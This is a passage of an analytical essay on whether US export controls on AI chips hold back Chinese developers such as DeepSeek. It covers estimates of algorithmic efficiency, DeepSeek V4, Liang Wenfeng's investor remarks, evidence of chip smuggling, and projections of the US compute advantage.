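This is a serious challenge to the purpose of the controls, which the government introduced in 2022 partly to slow China's military modernisation. A limit on data-centre chips will not stop drones from running targeting software. But Brundage's claim was about broadly capable models and how many copies of them a country can run. A country can have excellent drones and still lack the chips to run thousands of copies of a model doing research or hacking at once. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that compute is irrelevant, and their proposal includes hardware limits.

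### A relative lead and a fixed danger

Efficiency poses a deeper problem for plans to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett considers a plan under which states would ban training runs above a compute limit and monitor all large clusters of chips. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model may take less compute than the limit allows, and eventually someone could do it on a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably be unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

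How soon this might happen depends on how fast the requirements fall, and estimates of that rate differ widely. For each estimate, the table shows how long it would be before a training run that needs 10,000 chips today could be done with 100, or with one, without taking longer to finish.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 100 chips are enough | Time until one chip is enough |
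|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, slowest | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years | 15.5 years |
| RAND | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Barnett, slowest | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Foundation for American Innovation, fastest | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Barnett, fastest | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The 60-fold estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to do something an earlier model could do. That kind of progress is the relevant one here, though the estimate is far higher than the others. All these times assume a constant rate of progress. Better chips would shorten them, and the memory a large model needs might lengthen them.

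Brundage and the critics can both be right, because keeping a relative lead is different from controlling access to a fixed capability. A country with more compute can keep its relative lead however efficient everyone becomes. But a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if someone else had a better one. Export controls can only delay when developers with less compute are able to build such a model. If the compute required falls 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute can build it less than seven months later, compared with 20 to 27 months at Amodei's and RAND's rates.

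Some defenders of the controls accept this. The Foundation for American Innovation expected GPT-4-generation models to spread whatever governments did, and concluded that policy would have to shift to defending against misuse. On this view, the delay is valuable if governments use it to prepare.

Barnett does not conclude that the controls are futile. He recommends stricter enforcement, because falling compute requirements are more dangerous when many chips are untracked. He also wants to keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. But a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research on better algorithms, which chip controls do not do directly.

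### How much compute new methods need

Chip controls might still slow such research indirectly if researchers needed a lot of compute to discover better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

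The results support the critics. A limit of either eight H100s or the total operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. A quarter of the improvements required a negligible number of operations. Barnett concluded that US export controls were unlikely to slow the progress of algorithms in rival countries.

The compute requirements are rising, however. Among improvements that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still only about half the size of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

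These figures probably understate how much compute the research requires. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and showing that an idea still works in a very large model can take far more compute than the original study. Barnett also counted every improvement equally, regardless of how much compute it saved.

Sanderson and colleagues measured how much compute different methods save. They distinguished methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly when compute is plentiful, and compared them by training two small language models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million. Each training run lasted 50,000 steps. They scored each method by dividing the number of steps an unmodified model needed to reach a given accuracy by the number the modified model needed. A score of 2 means the method halves the compute required, and a score below 1 means it increases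 the compute required.

| Method | Expected to help | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network stable) | At any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | At any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reduces memory traffic) | At any scale | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | At any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
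| Multi-query attention (stores less data per token) | At large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with fewer others) | At large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three methods show that researchers with very little compute can make real progress. FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it might be smaller still in a model like V3. The last two methods came closer to breaking even in the larger model, as expected, but still gave no net gain, so the experiment does not show that they help at large scale.

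Drawing on earlier papers, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixtures of experts improve compute efficiency 7- to 11-fold and that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves it 20- to 50-fold. Both methods need a lot of compute, while methods that help at any scale mostly reduce compute use by less than half. The researchers conclude that chip controls can slow progress but cannot stop it. Neither their study nor Barnett's covers reinforcement learning, the method behind R1.

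A method that needs "a lot of compute" may still need no more than Chinese companies have. The estimate of the transformer's gain comes from experiments in which its inventors trained every model on one machine with eight chips. Mixtures of experts need much more compute, and according to Sanderson and colleagues they help most in training runs of over 10²³ operations. By a standard approximation (six operations per active parameter per token), DeepSeek's training run for V3 was about 30 times that size. The controls had not kept DeepSeek from using mixtures of experts, one of the most valuable methods that need large-scale compute.

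## Whether a shortage of compute has held back Chinese AI companies

Brundage expected reinforcement learning and inference to use up whatever compute better methods saved. In January 2025 this was mostly a forecast, since the reinforcement learning for R1 had taken only a twentieth as many chip-hours as training V3. Developers have since shifted a great deal of compute to both reinforcement learning and inference.

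### Reinforcement learning and inference since R1

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported in June 2025 that AI companies still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Seven months later, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by the same analysts, credited reinforcement learning with the major recent gains in capability. By then, Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The newsletter Signal to Noise put post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, at 80% of the compute used to train leading models. Because that figure comes from a commentator rather than a developer, the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

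Researchers disagree about how much the extra compute improves models. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, while reinforcement learning of R1's kind gives one score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that developers now use compute far less efficiently. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to a similar argument by Ord. It accepts that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more is often cheaper than further training, but argues that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that inference compute alone could not solve. There is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1. If returns are low, a company short of chips could make fewer improvements,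 which supports Brundage's argument, but its rivals would also gain less from their extra chips, which weakens it.

The growth of inference is easier to see. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, counted 59.2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the week of 9–15 November 2026, more than for any other model. Two months earlier, the weekly figure was 15.8 trillion, according to China National Radio's *调用量冲上全球第一* (2026). The November figure is four times the number of tokens in V3's pretraining data.

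Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, as its predecessor V4-Flash does, one week of this traffic took up to half as much arithmetic as all of V3's pretraining. The real amount was probably lower, because providers can reuse stored results when text repeats. But OpenRouter's count excludes traffic from DeepSeek's own app and DeepSeek's direct customers.

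### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the approximation used earlier for V3, that took about three times as many operations as V3 had. Training compute as a whole grows fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would have grown more than sixfold in the 16 months between V3 and V4. One would expect slower growth from a company short of chips, though a company that simply preferred cheap models might have made the same choice.

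Much of the engineering in V4 went into reducing the computation and memory needed for long texts. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in a long document or chain of reasoning. V4 combines two shortcuts. One compresses the stored record of earlier tokens and then uses only selected parts of it. The other compresses the record much more heavily and uses all of it. In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored record.

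DeepSeek also extended the reinforcement learning it had used for R1. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work (carrying out tasks with software tools), then distilled them into one model. DeepSeek judged this model slightly weaker at reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models. R1 had come out four months after OpenAI first showed o1, so by this estimate the gap had stayed about the same.

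V4-Pro was a good model, but DeepSeek acknowledged at its release that limited high-end compute was restricting the company's ability to run it.

### What Liang told investors

Liang was much more explicit in a meeting with investors in May 2026. Many reports relied on a transcript of the meeting that spread on Chinese social media in July. The business site Huxiu published the text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that software had transcribed the recording and AI had tidied it up without separating the speakers, and that the numbers might be wrong. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the transcript when Feng (2026) wrote about it on 26 July in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. The best source is *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, by 李 and 温 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. The newspaper's reporters obtained the record, and firms that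 had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. This is good evidence that Liang made these arguments, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

Liang told the investors that compute explained every difference between Chinese and American AI, including talent. Liang estimated that the largest models in the world used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. Training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the chips needed for research. According to the text on Huxiu, DeepSeek had secured 16,000 of the Huawei chips, or 8% of the number needed for training.

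Liang also said that Silicon Valley might be reaching the limits of scaling, but that DeepSeek had never had enough compute to get near them. Liang added that V4 was as large as DeepSeek's chips allowed, and that lower costs let the company train a larger model on the same chips. This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described.

Reports differ on how far behind Liang thought DeepSeek was. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, had about a twentieth of the compute of the leading American companies, and aimed to narrow the gap to three to six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a gap of six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole. The six-month figure may come from combining the current gap with the target.

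A gap of 12 to 18 months would mean DeepSeek had lost ground since R1, as Brundage expected, while the V4 paper's estimate of three to six months would mean it had not. The estimates may differ partly because the paper's covers only reasoning tests. Both also come from DeepSeek, which had reason to make the gap look small when presenting a model and to blame a shortage of compute when asking investors for money to buy more.

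Liang put DeepSeek's hardware at the equivalent of only about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated 50,000, and Amodei had relied on a similar number. The two counts may not be comparable, since SemiAnalysis included High-Flyer's chips and the H series runs from the weak H20 to the much stronger H200. But if Liang's number is even roughly right, Amodei underestimated the shortage.

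### Rationed users and late models

In the same meeting Liang predicted that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit DeepSeek's sales to businesses. Six months later the company did not have enough compute for its free users. On 16 November users of its app and website reported daily limits, which some reached in under two hours, and a cap of about 40,000 characters per message. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* adds that DeepSeek had stopped supporting long conversations inactive for more than a week, or in some cases for 72 hours. In notices to users, DeepSeek attributed the restrictions to a lack of computing power. It had also had at least five partial outages since the start of October, one lasting five hours.

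Any company that gives away an expensive service has a reason to ration it, and American companies limit free use too. DeepSeek had made the problem worse by offering no subscription, although some users said they would gladly pay. But money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. China National Radio cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in October, which investors expected it to spend mainly on computing infrastructure. V4's efficiency had not ended the shortage, because use of the cheaper model grew faster than DeepSeek could add chips.

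Two other Chinese developers faced delays. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. New US limits on compute could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

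These reports are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than they seem. The new limits had been in force for only a week, so they cannot explain why Z.AI was already late. Moonshot's delay was only a forecast. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. The reports do show how much both companies depended on American models to learn from and foreign data centres to train in, which were outside China's control.

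### Open models and Huawei's chips

The best evidence against a crippling shortage is the models Chinese companies have released. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models in large enough numbers to worry Congress. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and attributed the trend to the models' low cost, quality and ease of customisation, according to *The Record*.

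DeepSeek's prices also seem consistent with a shortage of compute. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 to a quarter of the original, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). But Liang said the original price was high because DeepSeek feared too much demand. Even after the cut, DeepSeek set its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months. The low price therefore shows that each answer was cheap to produce, but DeepSeek may still have been unable to produce as many as people wanted.

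V4 also runs on Huawei chips, which is relevant to the claim that controls push China towards its own hardware. Gupta and colleagues saw software as the main obstacle to that shift, but Liang thought it was ceasing to be one because AI can now write much of the code needed to move a model from Nvidia's chips to another company's. DeepSeek was also working on TileLang, a programming language that makes such moves easier. Liang thought the remaining obstacle was that Huawei could not make enough chips.

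Running a finished model on Huawei chips is easier than training one on them. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang wanted to train on more Chinese chips but expected Huawei's training chips to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. DeepSeek would therefore have to wait until almost two years after R1 for the chips that were supposed to make the export controls irrelevant.

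### How Chinese companies got round the controls

Neither side can treat these results as a fair test of the controls, because Chinese companies always had access to more chips than the rules were meant to allow. They could legally rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, and the US government's approval of H200 sales in December 2025 gave them another legal source. By July 2026, critics of the government's enforcement were arguing that the government had given Chinese companies far more compute than a strict policy would have.

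Smuggling added more compute. SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with trade statistics. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

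The figures leave little doubt that many AI servers reached China indirectly. They are weaker evidence of how many were illegal, because the trade category also covers ordinary servers and the average price does not distinguish smuggled chips from licensed H200s. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data behind its estimate.

If Chinese developers closed part of the gap through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, their results overstate what they could have achieved with their own compute. They would also have depended indirectly on the American chips used to train those models. In *R and D vs training compute*, Epoch AI looked for a related effect in the accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments of its own and be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final training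 runs. MiniMax fitted that pattern but Z.AI did not, and Epoch AI drew no firm conclusion because the comparison included only three companies.

All this weakens both the critics' claim that Chinese companies succeeded despite the controls and the defenders' case, because a policy that left those companies with this much access to chips may have delayed China very little. The test Heim and Huang were waiting for never really happened, because Chinese companies could replace their older data centres partly with rented, licensed and smuggled chips.

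### The November 2026 rule and Rhodium's projections

The Commerce Department moved to close the largest legal route on 16 November 2026 (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The rule also requires licences for five more countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A few days later the department blacklisted seven firms in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

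Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, projects how the compute installed in the United States might compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Under robust enforcement of export controls, which would also end H200 sales, the American advantage in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times. In the alternative scenario, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers.

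| Projected US advantage in compute | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

These are projections, and Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two more likely than either. If Chinese chip production grows slowly regardless of US policy, enforcement more than triples the American advantage in 2030. But critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argue that tighter controls speed up China's own chipmaking. If enforcement turns slow growth into quick growth, the advantage in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and the United States gains only a few years of a larger lead. In AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), experts expected the curbs to reduce access to chips in the short term and strengthen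 the push for Chinese ones.

### Brundage's expectations

In early 2025, Brundage also predicted that developers would protect their models against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since done so, and the delay at Z.AI suggests that their safeguards now have some effect.

Brundage also expected Nvidia to use DeepSeek's success to argue for looser rules. Nvidia did keep pressing for looser rules, but in 2026 Huang mainly argued for keeping China dependent on American compute. That argument makes sense only if Chinese companies still need American compute, so it is closer to Brundage's view of chips than to the claim that DeepSeek had made them unimportant.

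The suggestion that China might lead in open models has held up well, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Brundage doubted whether DeepSeek would stay open, but so far it has. It released V4's parameters, and Liang told investors that it would not keep a stronger model for itself while publishing a weaker one. Liang says DeepSeek loses little by being open, because other companies cannot run its models as cheaply as it can. That reason would weaken if DeepSeek remained so short of chips that customers had to use other providers.
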